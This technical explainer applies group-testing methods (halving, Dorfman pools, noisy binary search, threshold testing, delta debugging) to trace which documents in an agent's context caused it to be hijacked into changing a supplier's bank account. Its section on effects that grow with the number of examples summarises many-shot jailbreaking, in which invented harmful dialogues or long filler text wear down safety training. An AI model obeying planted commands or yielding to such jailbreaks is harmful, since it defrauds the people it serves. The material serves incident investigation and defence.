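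According to Aldridge and colleagues, two rounds are enough in theory to approach the counting bound with a vanishing chance of error, and four are enough to do so with certainty. They also report that Dorfman's scheme was the most widely used pooled testing scheme during the Covid-19 pandemic, although others needed fewer tests. It was simple and took only two rounds, which mattered because laboratory tests were slow.

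### Which test fits which cause

A pool of blood samples tests positive if at least one sample is infected. Everything above relies on this rule, but a test on a language model follows it only if the type of test fits the type of cause.

In the TracLLM paper, Wang and colleagues exactly define two kinds of cause, whose names they take from cooperative game theory. Let *C* be the set of culprits. As before, *b*(*S*) = 1 means that the items in *S* produce the behaviour.

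- In an *existence game*, *b*(*S*) = 1 exactly when *S* contains at least one member of *C*. This is an any-of cause.
- In a *unanimity game*, *b*(*S*) = 1 exactly when *S* contains every member of *C*. This is an all-of cause.

In the existence game, if the investigator keeps only a pool *G*, the behaviour appears exactly when *G* contains a culprit. This is the same rule as in pooled blood testing. If the investigator deletes *G* instead, the behaviour stops only when *G* contained every culprit. A removal test on a small pool will therefore almost always show no change, whether or not the pool contains a culprit.

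In the unanimity game, removal and inclusion tests swap roles. The behaviour needs every culprit, so deleting *G* stops it exactly when *G* contains at least one. Removal therefore follows the same rule as blood testing, with "the behaviour stops" as the positive result. An inclusion test is positive only if *G* contains every culprit.

| Kind of cause | Keeping only *G* produces the behaviour if | Deleting *G* stops the behaviour if | Test to use |
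|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | *G* contains at least one culprit | *G* contains all the culprits | Inclusion |
| All-of | *G* contains all the culprits | *G* contains at least one culprit | Removal |
| Single culprit | *G* contains the culprit | *G* contains the culprit | Either |

Halving, Hwang's method, COMP and DD therefore also work for all-of causes, with two adjustments. The investigator deletes pools instead of keeping them, and leaves each culprit in the context once it is found, because the behaviour would stop without it.

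The wrong test can identify the wrong item without any sign of error. If items 100 and 900 cause the behaviour only together, for example, halving by inclusion fails. Keeping items 1 to 512 doesn't produce the behaviour, so the search moves to the upper half. No later pool contains both items either, so all ten runs are negative and the search ends at item 1,024, which is unrelated to the behaviour. Halving by removal makes the same mistake if items 100 and 900 are each enough alone. In both cases, a final run with only the identified item would reveal the error and would use 2,200 tokens.

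It is better to find out first whether the culprits work alone or need each other. The investigator splits the items into two random halves and runs each half by itself, which also tests the removal of the other half. If both halves produce the behaviour, each contains culprits that work alone, which calls for inclusion tests. If neither does, the culprits are in both halves and need each other, which calls for removal tests. If only one half produces it, the other contains no culprits under either definition, so the investigator can drop it and split the remaining half in the same way. A random split separates two culprits about half the time, so the answer usually comes early. The first two runs use 208,800 tokens in total.

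Some causes fit neither definition, such as threshold causes and commands that a warning in another document can disable.

### Counting tokens instead of tests

The usual measure in group testing is the number of tests, regardless of their size. *Detecting Deficiencies* (2014) explicitly assumes that testing a group counts as one unit, however large the group is. That is reasonable for blood tests but wrong for a language model, where testing a pool of 512 items takes nearly 50 times as much compute as testing a single item.

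The best method can change when some tests take more computing than others. *Group Testing for Efficiently Sampling Hypergraphs When Tests Have Variable Costs* (2020) compares two ways of finding small sets of items that are defective only in combination. One needs fewer tests, but the other should be faster for the power-grid problem that motivated the study, because a positive test there takes much more computing than a negative one.

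When the incident has one culprit, the main procedures require the following numbers of tests and rounds. A round is a batch of runs that can all take place at once.

| Procedure | Runs | Rounds | Item text only (tokens) | With the instruction repeated (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item alone | 1,024 | 1 | 204,800 | 2,252,800 |
| Dorfman, 32 pools of 32 | 64 | 2 | 211,200 | 339,200 |
| Four-way splitting | 15 | 5 | 204,600 | 234,600 |
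| Halving by inclusion | 10 | 10 | 204,600 | 224,600 |
| Ten fixed pools | 10 | 1 | 1,024,000 | 1,044,000 |
| Halving by removal | 10 | 10 | 1,843,400 | 1,863,400 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,024 | 1 | 209,510,400 | 211,558,400 |

Halving by inclusion processes almost exactly as much item text as testing every item alone, because its pools contain 512, 256, 128 items and so on down to one, for a total of 1,023. No other choice of inclusion pools can improve on this in the worst case. If a pool of *s* items out of *m* candidates comes back negative, the model has processed *s* items and *m* − *s* candidates remain to be searched. However the pools are chosen, the worst-case total is at least *m* − 1 items. Halving is still cheaper because the model processes the instruction ten times instead of 1,024 times. At $2 per million input tokens, this lowers the total cost from $4.50 to $0.45.

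The size of that saving depends on how long the instruction is compared with an item. In the incident, the instruction is ten times as long. If the context instead consisted of 100 reports of 5,000 tokens each, with a 500-token instruction, testing each report alone would take 550,000 tokens and halving would take 498,500, a saving of only 9%. If the instruction is cached, the saving almost disappears even in the incident, because halving then processes 206,600 new tokens and single-item testing 206,800. Single-item testing can still use far more output tokens, since 1,024 replies of 300 tokens total 307,200, against 3,000 for halving. The investigator can avoid this difference too by reading probabilities instead of generating text.

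With three any-of culprits, the procedure with the fewest runs no longer uses the fewest tokens.

| Procedure | Runs | Rounds | Input tokens, with the instruction repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang's method | at most 29 | up to 29 | at most about 0.5 million |
| Repeated halving | at most 33 | up to 33 | about 1.3 million |
| 90 random pools with COMP | 90 | 1 | about 4.8 million |
| Dorfman, pools of 19 | at most 111 | 2 | at most about 0.4 million |
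| Every item alone | 1,024 | 1 | about 2.3 million |

Dorfman's 1943 scheme uses the fewest tokens here, because each item appears in one small pool and only a few appear again in the second and final round. The random pools use more than twice as many tokens as testing every item alone, because each item appears in about 22 of them. They make sense only if the number of calls is the constraint, for example when the service limits requests per minute.

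Small pools also protect against dilution. In pooled blood testing, many healthy samples can dilute an infected one until the test misses it, and a planted command may likewise lose its effect among hundreds of other documents. An investigator who trusts only pools of up to 32 items can test 32 pools once each, then find a single culprit by halving the positive pool five times. This takes 37 runs and 285,000 tokens, about a quarter more tokens than halving from the start.

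The cost of removal tests depends mainly on the number of runs, because every run contains most of the context. Pooling therefore saves a lot of money. Halving takes 1.86 million tokens ($3.73), while leave-one-out takes 211.6 million ($423). For three all-of culprits, Hwang's method stays under 6 million tokens, while Dorfman's scheme, the cheapest for inclusion tests, would take up to 22.7 million.

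If the behaviour continues after a deletion, the deleted items were not needed, and the investigator can leave them out of all later runs. For a single culprit in a random position, this reduces the average amount of item text processed during removal from 1,843,400 tokens to 1,024,000. Halving by inclusion would take only a fifth of that, so removal is worth the extra tokens only when the two half-context runs, or a failed confirmation, suggest that several items had to act together.

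## What changes when the same test can give different answers?

Ten halvings find a single culprit among 1,024 items only if all ten results are right. If each result is wrong one time in ten, the search finds the culprit in 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of cases and otherwise ends on the wrong item. Testing ten fixed pools, one for each binary digit of the item's number, is no more reliable, because one wrong digit gives the number of a different item. An investigator can make either method more reliable with extra runs, and the number needed depends on the kind of error.

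### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation is deliberate. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. At ordinary settings, a planted command may therefore work in some runs and fail in others with the same input.

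Runs at temperature 0 often differ on shared servers, though that setting should make them repeatable. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The runs produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

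The same test can give different answers because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers. One user's output can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. The problem is worst in models that reason at length, because a small rounding difference in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought.

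Investigators who run a model on their own hardware can remove this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 outputs were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same technique to SGLang, an open-source program for serving models.

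A repeatable test can still be unreliable, however. If a culprit triggers the behaviour in 30% of random draws, a fully deterministic setup gives the same result every time a given pool is rerun, so rerunning it can't reveal that rate. To measure the rate, the investigator still has to sample at the agent's normal temperature, with a new random seed each time.

Three other problems have nothing to do with rounding or sampling:

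- The check on the output can be wrong, especially if another language model does the judging.
- The behaviour may sometimes occur without a culprit. The agent in the supplier incident might occasionally edit an account on its own initiative.
- A culprit may have less effect in a large pool, where more documents compete with it.

### Matching the noise to a model

Aldridge and colleagues describe several standard models of error in group testing. The table applies four of them to inclusion tests, where a positive result means the behaviour appears. The Greek letters are error rates between 0 and 1.

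| Noise model | Chance of a positive result with no culprit in the pool | Chance with at least one culprit | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric errors | *ρ* | 1 − *ρ* | A judge that errs equally often in both directions |
| Misses only (the *Z channel*) | 0 | 1 − *ϑ* | A culprit that works in only some runs |
| False alarms only (*addition noise*) | *φ* | 1 | Behaviour that sometimes occurs without a culprit |
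| Dilution | 0 | 1 − *ϑ*^*ℓ* with *ℓ* culprits | Several any-of culprits, each working in only some runs |

Server-side rounding changes a result only when the model is close to a tie between outputs. It can change the result in either direction, so treating the errors as symmetric is roughly right. Crashed runs are easier to handle, because the investigator knows the result is missing and can repeat the run. If a fifth of runs crash, the search needs about a quarter more runs.

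The dilution model's error rate depends on the number of culprits in the pool rather than the number of items, so despite its name, it does not describe a culprit that weakens as the pool grows. With one culprit, it is identical to the misses-only model. *Robust Recovery of Sparse Support in Constrained Group Testing* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer match from laboratory testing, where a pool is modeled as positive only if its average viral load reaches the test's detection limit. Doubling the pool with healthy samples halves the average and can push it below the limit. A language model need not have such a sharp limit, but the error rate would depend on pool size in a similar way.

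In removal tests, where the investigator deletes text and checks whether the behaviour stops, random variation produces false positives rather than false negatives. If the culprit triggers the behaviour in only 30% of runs, deleting irrelevant text will appear to stop it in the other 70%.

The type of error determines which results can be trusted. If tests can miss the behaviour but never give false alarms, a single appearance of the behaviour proves that the pool contains a culprit. If the only errors are false alarms, a single clean run clears every item in the pool, so COMP, which clears any item found in a negative pool, still works. It needs 1/(1 − *φ*) times as many pools, where *φ* is the false-alarm rate, or 11% more when that rate is 10%.

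Symmetric errors make COMP unreliable. In the earlier design with 90 random pools and three culprits, each culprit enters about 22 pools, and COMP clears it if any of them is wrongly negative. With 10% errors, each culprit has a 1 − 0.975⁹⁰, or 90%, chance of being cleared. *Noisy COMP* instead uses the share of an item's pools that were positive. In this design, the expected share is 90% for a culprit and 56% for an innocent item, because many of the innocent item's pools also contain a culprit. Li and colleagues use a related rule that adds points to an item for each positive pool and subtracts points for each negative one, so a single wrong result can't clear it.

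### Channel capacity

The counting bound in the previous section has a version for noisy tests, taken from communication theory. The true answer to a test is whether the pool contains a culprit, and the observed result may differ from it. *Channel capacity* is the largest average amount of information, in bits, that one observed result can carry about the true answer. One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

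Let *U* be the true answer and *Y* the observed result. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no result that has probability *x* of being yes is its *entropy*,

*h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*),

which is 1 bit at *x* = ½ and 0 when the result is certain. Some of the uncertainty about *Y* comes from not knowing *U*, and the rest is noise that would remain even if the investigator knew *U*. The information in a test is the total minus the noise, *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*), where *H* stands for entropy. The capacity *C* is the highest value this difference can reach when the investigator is free to choose how often pools contain a culprit.

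If the test is wrong equally often in both directions, at rate *ρ*, the noise is *h*(*ρ*) whatever the true answer is. A yes-or-no result carries at most 1 bit in total, so *C* = 1 − *h*(*ρ*). With an error rate of 10%, *h*(0.1) = 0.469 and *C* = 0.531, so the test provides about half as much information as one that is always right.

The bound on the number of tests follows in three steps. Picking out one set of *k* culprits among *n* items takes log₂ C(*n*, *k*) bits, where C(*n*, *k*) is again the number of possible sets. *T* tests provide at most *TC* bits in total, even if the investigator chooses each one after seeing the earlier results. To identify the culprits with near certainty, the investigator therefore needs approximately

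*T* ≥ log₂ C(*n*, *k*) / *C*.

For one culprit in the incident, the formula gives 10/0.531, or about 19 tests. Accepting a 5% chance of failure lowers this only to 18. When tests are reliable, *C* is 1 and the formula is the same as the counting bound.

Suppose that the behaviour appears in 30% of runs when the pool contains the culprit and never otherwise. Only pools that contain the culprit add noise, and each adds *h*(0.3) = 0.881 bits. If a share *q* of the pools contain the culprit, the average information per test is *h*(0.3*q*) − 0.881*q*. This peaks at 0.177 bits when *q* = 0.38, so the bound is about 57 tests. The most informative first pool therefore contains 38% of the items rather than half.

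| Culprits among 1,024 items | Reliable tests | 10% symmetric errors | 30% behaviour rate, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 57 |
| 2 | 19 | 36 | 108 |
| 3 | 28 | 52 | 155 |

Errors by the judge make the last column much worse. If the judge mislabels 5% of outputs in each direction, the behaviour seems to appear in 32% of runs with the culprit and 5% of runs without it. The capacity falls to 0.097 bits, and the bound for one culprit rises from 57 tests to 104. Most of the loss comes from false alarms, because seeing the behaviour no longer proves that the culprit was present. For the supplier incident, this is a strong reason to have software check for the tool call instead of asking a model whether the agent misbehaved.

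### Repeating each test

The simplest defence is to test each pool several times and accept the majority result. If each run is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is correct, three runs give the wrong majority with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. All ten halvings then succeed in 0.972¹⁰ ≈ 75% of searches.

| Runs per halving | Chance of a wrong majority | Chance that the search succeeds | Total runs | Average runs if each vote stops once decided |
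|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 75% | 30 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.86% | 92% | 50 | 33 |
| 7 | 0.27% | 97% | 70 | 44 |

The improvement in the last column comes from skipping runs that can't affect the result. If the first three of five runs agree, the other two can't change the majority. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (Teo and Scarlett, 2021) uses the same shortcut in its experiments.

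Majority voting is the wrong rule when the only errors are misses. At a behaviour rate of 30%, most runs are clean even when the culprit is in the pool, so a majority vote would usually miss it. A better rule is to run the pool until the behaviour appears once or until enough clean runs have accumulated. A pool with the culprit produces *m* clean runs in a row with probability 0.7^*m*, which first drops below 1% at *m* = 13. With a limit of 13 runs per pool, halving takes up to 130 runs, and about 82 on average, because pools with the culprit usually show the behaviour early. It finds the culprit about 95% of the time.

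Testing both halves in turn is better still. The investigator alternates between them, one run at a time, until the behaviour appears. If false alarms never occur, the half that produced it certainly contains a culprit. Each halving takes 2/0.3 − 0.5 = 6.2 runs on average, so the whole search takes about 62, close to the bound of 57. If neither half produces the behaviour in 13 runs each, the cause is probably all-of, and removal tests are needed.

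This search uses about 1.4 million input tokens ($2.77 at the earlier price), compared with 224,600 for halving with reliable tests. The control runs may use even more tokens than the search. One clean full-context control means little at a 30% behaviour rate, and running 13 takes 2.7 million tokens. Controls without any items use far fewer tokens. Running 300 of them takes 600,000 tokens, and if all are clean, the investigator can be 95% confident that the agent makes the change unprompted in fewer than 1% of runs.

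Some investigators can avoid repeating the test by reading the model's token probabilities. If the unwanted action depends on a single token, one run shows whether that token's probability is 0.3 or 0. But an agent that reasons before it acts may reach the same action through many chains of thought, and one run gives the action's probability after only one of them.

### Updating the suspects after each run

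Voting wastes information because it treats a 3–2 majority the same as a 5–0 one, and halving then discards the losing items for good. *Bayesian updating* instead gives each item a probability of being the culprit and revises it after every run, so a single result that might be wrong never rules an item out.

Suppose there is one culprit among 1,024 items, and each test has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, whether or not the culprit is present. Each item starts with a 1/1,024 probability of being the culprit. The investigator keeps items 1 to 512, and the behaviour appears. That result has probability 0.9 if the culprit is among the kept items and 0.1 if it isn't, so the investigator multiplies the probability of each kept item by 0.9 and of each other item by 0.1. The new values add up to 0.5, so the investigator divides each by 0.5 to make them add up to 1 again. There is now a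 90% chance that the culprit is among the kept items.

The next pool should contain about half of the total probability, which is now 284 items from the first pool instead of 256. Suppose that the behaviour doesn't appear this time. The investigator multiplies those 284 by 0.1 and everything else by 0.9, then rescales:

| Items | At the start | After run 1 (behaviour appears) | After run 2 (it doesn't) |
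|---|---|---|---|
| 1–284, in both pools | 28% | 50% | 10% |
| 285–512, in the first pool only | 22% | 40% | 72% |
| 513–1,024, in neither pool | 50% | 10% | 18% |

The last group has risen from 10% to 18% without being tested. The second result was a little surprising if the first was right, so it makes an error in the first more likely. If later results also suggest that the first was wrong, the search will automatically return to the last group, whereas ordinary halving would never test those items again. The investigator stops when one item's probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%.

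Choosing each pool to split the remaining probability in this way is called *noisy binary search*. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, quote a guarantee from 1974 by Burnashev and Zigangirov for errors at a fixed, known rate. With a permitted failure probability *δ*, the average number of tests is at most

(log₂ *n* + log₂(1/*δ*) + log₂((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)) / *C*.

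For the incident with *δ* = 5%, this gives 33 tests. Voting with five runs takes about the same number when it stops early, but fails 8% of the time, so the practical advantage at this size is modest. Gretta and Price found something similar in simulations with much noisier tests. Their method began to beat repetition at about 1,000 items, and at a billion items repetition needed 2.3 times as many tests.

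Gretta and Price's method also handles an error rate that changes from one position to another. This is useful if the investigator keeps the first *i* items, the behaviour rate rises gradually with *i*, and the goal is to find where it crosses a chosen level. Software engineers have a related problem when they want to find which code change introduced an intermittent bug. Gretta and Price mention a tool that uses noisy binary search for this.

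When misses are the only errors, the same updating method needs different multipliers. A clean run multiplies the probability of each item in the pool by 0.7 and leaves the others unchanged before rescaling. If the behaviour appears, the probability of every item outside the pool drops to zero.

### When there are several culprits

The one-culprit calculation does not carry over directly, because a positive pool no longer makes every item outside it less suspicious. Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, showed that two rounds of tests are enough for any-of causes with symmetric errors. The first round uses random pools to find a set of *k* suspects that is mostly right. In the second, the investigator tests each suspect repeatedly on its own and, in parallel, uses noisy COMP on the other items to find any culprits that the first round missed. The number of tests is at most about

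*k* log₂(*n*/*k*) / (1 − *h*(*ρ*)) + *k* log₂ *k* / (½ log₂(1/(4*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)))).

The first term is essentially the capacity bound, and the second accounts for retesting the suspects. The best decoder for the first round has to compare every possible set of culprits, which Scarlett treats as infeasible in general. But for three culprits in the incident, there are 178 million possible sets, which a computer can check.

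Teo and Scarlett replaced the random pools with noisy binary search. In the simplest of their three algorithms, the investigator splits the items into *k* groups and tests each group several times. Noisy binary searches then find the culprits in each positive group one by one, as in repeated halving. Their most refined version has the same first term as Scarlett's formula and a smaller second term, and the investigator doesn't need to know the number of culprits in advance. They report that the simple version used significantly fewer tests in simulations than the best methods that fix all pools beforehand. As with ordinary halving, the drawback is the time spent waiting for results.

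Both guarantees apply as the number of items grows without limit, and they leave out terms that matter in a small search. For the incident, with three culprits and a 10% error rate, Scarlett's formula gives 54 tests and the refined one gives 49, which can't be realistic because it is below the capacity bound of 52. A more dependable estimate comes from repeated halving with votes of up to seven runs, which takes about 147 runs on average and finds all three culprits 91% of the time.

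*Isolate and then Identify* (Wang and Guruswami, 2024) extends these results by reaching the capacity-based first term for general noise, including unequal rates of misses and false alarms. The investigator first divides the items into groups and repeatedly tests a random half of each group. With 10% symmetric errors, about 10% of these tests are positive if the group has no culprit, 50% if it has one, and at least 70% if it has more. The investigator drops the groups with no culprit and reshuffles those with more than one until every remaining group has exactly one.

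The last round identifies all of those culprits in parallel with an *error-correcting code*, a version of the ten fixed pools that tolerates a few wrong results. Each item gets a longer binary number, with extra check digits chosen so that any two items' numbers differ in many positions. If a few results are wrong, the number they produce matches no item but is still closest to the culprit's.

In this incident, choosing tests one at a time is still worth the wait if runs are short. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) calculates how many fixed pools the standard random designs need under symmetric noise, and finds that adaptive searches still do significantly better when culprits are relatively numerous. *Noisy Linear Group Testing* (Hintze, Krieg and colleagues, 2024) settles the case in which culprits make up a constant share of all items, which would be unusual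 for planted documents but could describe a large set of bad demonstrations. In that case, if tests can give both false positives and false negatives, the number of tests needed grows faster than the number of items, so pooling loses its main advantage.

### When errors repeat or depend on the pool

All these counts are predictions from noise models, not measurements on language models. The assumption most likely to fail is that errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate.

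Suppose that 10% of pools always give the wrong result, for example because they contain an email warning staff to ignore changes of bank details. Rerunning such a pool produces the same wrong answer, so a search with five votes per halving succeeds 35% of the time, the same as with one vote, and not the 92% given in the table of votes. An investigator can detect this problem by checking whether runs of one pool agree almost perfectly while different pools containing the same suspect disagree.

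The remedy is to test a different pool each time instead of retesting the same one. If the investigator draws half the items at random for each pool, only about half of the pools that contain the culprit will also contain the warning email, and the rest can expose the culprit. Bayesian updating can combine the results from these pools, but the investigator should assume a higher error rate than repeated runs of one pool would suggest.

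A rate that depends on pool size causes a different problem. The guarantees mostly rely on a condition that Aldridge and colleagues call *only defects matter*, meaning that innocent items don't affect the result. They cite examples in which this condition fails and the information per test shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. In the incident, suppose that the culprit works in 90% of runs in pools of up to 32 items but only 30% in larger ones, and that false alarms never occur. Two ways of searching then compare as follows:

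| Procedure | Average runs | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Halving from the start, testing both halves in turn | 35 | 1.28 million |
| 32 pools of 32, repeated if all are clean, then halving | 44 | 0.33 million |

Starting with small pools takes nine more runs but only a quarter of the tokens. The first 32 runs can be done in parallel, so it would usually finish sooner too. Before choosing, the investigator can insert a harmless test command into pools of several sizes and measure how often the agent follows it, which gives a rough idea of the pool size at which the rate begins to fall.

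## What if no single document is to blame?

Suppose two documents together caused the supplier incident: an email asking staff to use the account number on a new form, and the form, which reached the context separately. Neither has any effect alone. A random split into halves of 512 items separates the two with probability 512/1,023, or about half the time, and then neither half reproduces the behaviour. If the first split keeps them together, a later one will separate them, because halving ends with a single item. A search by inclusion tests will therefore usually end on a document that played no part, and it can never identify both of the documents responsible.

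Removal tests can find documents that cause the hijacking only in combination, and inclusion tests can find redundant culprits, where deleting one changes nothing. But some causes involve both patterns. Suppose the hijacking requires an email and a form it refers to, and the context contains two copies of the form. Deleting items one at a time finds the email but misses both copies of the form, because either can replace the other. Keeping items one at a time finds nothing, because no item is sufficient alone.

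### Effects that grow with the number of examples

The refund example assumed that the assistant starts to copy the staff at a specific number of bad replies. In the best-documented real case, the effect grows gradually. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and ends with a real harmful question. Anthropic's model Claude 2.0 still refused when the prompt held only a handful of dialogues. Anthropic tested up to 256 and found that, beyond a certain number, adding more raised the share of harmful answers.

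*Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) found that the effect follows a power law up to hundreds of demonstrations, so each doubling of their number reduces the harmful answer's negative log probability by the same factor. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the pattern on Llama-3.1-8B. Anthropic saw similar curves on harmless tasks, which suggests that models generally learn from examples in their context this way. Honest but mistaken demonstrations could then add up as hostile ones do. These models are old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to a current agent's, but the shape of the curve matters for the search.

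To see why, suppose that demonstrations in which staff update account details without asking together caused the incident, and that the behaviour rate with *n* of them is e^(−8/√*n*). The numbers are invented, but the curve is a power law of the kind just described.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 16 | 44 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rate | 0.03% | 1.8% | 14% | 30% | 37% | 61% |

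With 44 demonstrations, the agent changes the account number in 30% of runs. Deleting one demonstration lowers the rate by 0.4 percentage points. An investigator would need about 190,000 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Deleting half of the demonstrations lowers the rate to 18%, and about 200 runs of each version would give the same chance of detecting that drop.

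Context length may matter as well as the number of bad examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and concluded that length was the main factor in an attack's success. Even repeated demonstrations or random dummy text could get past a model's safety training. In Liu's lookup experiments, content mattered far more than length, but recalling a code is a different behaviour from refusing a request. If length matters for an agent, deleting any large block of text may weaken the hijacked behaviour and make harmless documents look responsible. Replacing the block with ordinary text of the same length can check for this.

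Position may matter too. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that ends the prompt with one fixed example in which the assistant declines to help bypass security checks. If one final example can offset many earlier ones, demonstrations do not all have equal weight, and counting them only approximates their combined effect.

Text can gradually change a model's behavior even if it contains no demonstrations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' answers and tool calls can both shift after the models take in more text. Some of that text came from ordinary reading and research tasks in which nobody was trying to persuade the model.

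### What "the decisive demonstration" can mean

After an incident, managers will probably ask which example triggered the behaviour. In the shop with 60 bad replies and a threshold of 40, the answer depends on the order in which someone adds the replies. If they add them one at a time, the behaviour appears at the 40th-oldest reply when they start with the oldest, and at the 21st-oldest when they start with the newest. In a random order, each reply has a 1-in-60 chance of being decisive.

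The question has an answer in some situations. If the behaviour needs 40 bad replies and the context holds exactly 40, deleting any one of them stops it, so all 40 are decisive. If the shop added the replies over several months, its records can show which one brought the total to 40. This explains when the trouble began, but the 40th reply is no worse than the 39 before it.

When the effect grows gradually, the choice of threshold determines which demonstration appears to tip the model. On the invented curve, the behaviour rate passes 10% at the 13th demonstration and 50% at the 134th, but the 134th raises the rate by only 0.13 percentage points.

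A more useful question is how many bad replies it takes to produce the behaviour. If staff can recognise the 60 bad replies by reading them, the investigator can vary how many stay in the context, halving the range of possible thresholds with each run. If the tests are reliable, this takes six runs, and the shop then knows how many replies to delete.

### Threshold group testing

Reading the items does not always show which ones belong to the group. In *threshold group testing*, a pool tests positive if it contains at least *t* culprits. Dorfman's blood test is the case where *t* = 1.

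van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*, describe two ways to turn a threshold problem into an ordinary one. The investigator can put *t* − 1 known culprits into every pool, so that one more makes the test positive. For the shop, that means 39 known bad replies. Alternatively, each item can go into a pool *t* times, so that a single culprit reaches the threshold. Kim and colleagues' result with repeated demonstrations suggests that copies might work on a language model, but 40 copies of one reply may not have the same effect as 40 different ones.

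An investigator who knows neither *t* nor any of the culprits can still use the first method. Suppose the shop has 300 replies. The investigator puts them in any fixed order and uses halving to find the shortest opening stretch that produces the behaviour, which takes nine runs. Removing the last reply from this stretch leaves exactly *t* − 1 culprits, so adding a pool from the rest of the list produces the behaviour exactly when the pool contains a culprit. To find the culprits inside the stretch, the investigator puts the last reply back and deletes pools instead, since losing one culprit stops the behaviour.

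Pooling saves little here because culprits are so common. With 60 culprits among 300 replies, the counting bound shows that pooling needs at least 213 tests, while testing the replies one by one against the opening stretch takes about 300.

The comparison changes when all pools are fixed in advance. van der Hofstad and colleagues study reliable tests with a random design in which every item joins the same number of pools. When culprits are rare, a threshold makes no difference to the number of tests needed. When culprits are more common, but their share still shrinks toward zero as the collection grows, a higher threshold reduces that number. When culprits are a constant share, as in the shop, a natural class of designs with small pools fails even if the number of tests is proportional to *n* log *n*, while putting known culprits into every pool takes only *n* tests.

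The right pool size also depends on the threshold. A pool should contain close to *t* culprits on average, so that both results are about equally likely. According to van der Hofstad and colleagues, the best average when culprits are rare is 0.69 for *t* = 1, 1.68 for *t* = 2 and 9.67 for *t* = 10.

In *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds*, Tran, McMorrow and Scarlett (2026) let the investigator choose a different threshold for each test. A test with threshold *t* reveals whether an item is a culprit only if the pool contains exactly *t* − 1 other culprits, because with fewer or more the result is the same either way. Their method first uses ordinary tests to find most of the culprits. It then runs a second batch at the highest available threshold and classifies the doubtful items using the pools that happen to contain the right number of known culprits.

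When there are many culprits, group testing with a choice of thresholds needs fewer fixed pools than ordinary group testing. As the highest available threshold rises, the number of tests approaches the counting bound. Adaptive searches gain little from the extra thresholds because they can already get close to that bound without them.

For a language model, an investigator could set the threshold by choosing a cutoff for the behaviour rate. On the invented curve, a rate above 10% means the pool contains at least 13 culprits, and a rate above 50% means it contains at least 134. But Tran and colleagues assume exact thresholds and no noise, whereas rates estimated from repeated runs are noisy and give only approximate thresholds.

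An unclear threshold limits how accurately any search can identify the culprits. Tran and colleagues summarise earlier work by Peter Damaschke on tests that are always negative with up to *ℓ* culprits, always positive with at least *u*, and unpredictable in between. Exact identification is impossible if there is any whole number between *ℓ* and *u*. The best guarantee allows up to *u* − *ℓ* − 1 innocent items on the list and the same number of culprits missing from it. If the shop's assistant reliably follows the policy with up to ten bad replies and reliably breaks it with 40 or more, the list for a group of 60 culprits could include up to 29 innocent replies and miss up to 29 culprits. Threshold group testing can identify the group's members within these error limits, but it can't single out one of them.

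### Delta debugging on eight items

*Delta debugging* has a more modest goal, which is to find one small set of items that still produces the behaviour. Software engineers use it to shorten inputs that crash a program. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes its standard algorithm, *ddmin*, which always holds a current set known to produce the behaviour and starts by splitting it into two parts. It then repeats three steps:

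1. Test each part alone. If one produces the behaviour, make it the current set and split it in two.
2. If none does, leave out one part at a time. If the behaviour continues without a part, drop that part permanently.
3. If neither step helps, split the set into twice as many parts. Stop when every part is a single item.

Suppose that the incident has only eight items. The email is item 1, the form is item 8, and the agent misbehaves only when it receives both. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, trace the algorithm on an eight-line program with the same structure. Without repeated tests, the search runs as follows:

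| Run | Items kept | Does the behaviour appear? | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–4; 5–8 | No | Split into four pairs |
| 3–6 | 1 and 2; 3 and 4; 5 and 6; 7 and 8 | No | Leave out one pair at a time |
| 7 | 3–8 | No | Put 1 and 2 back |
| 8 | 1, 2, 5–8 | Yes | Drop 3 and 4 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 7, 8 | Yes | Drop 5 and 6, then split into single items |
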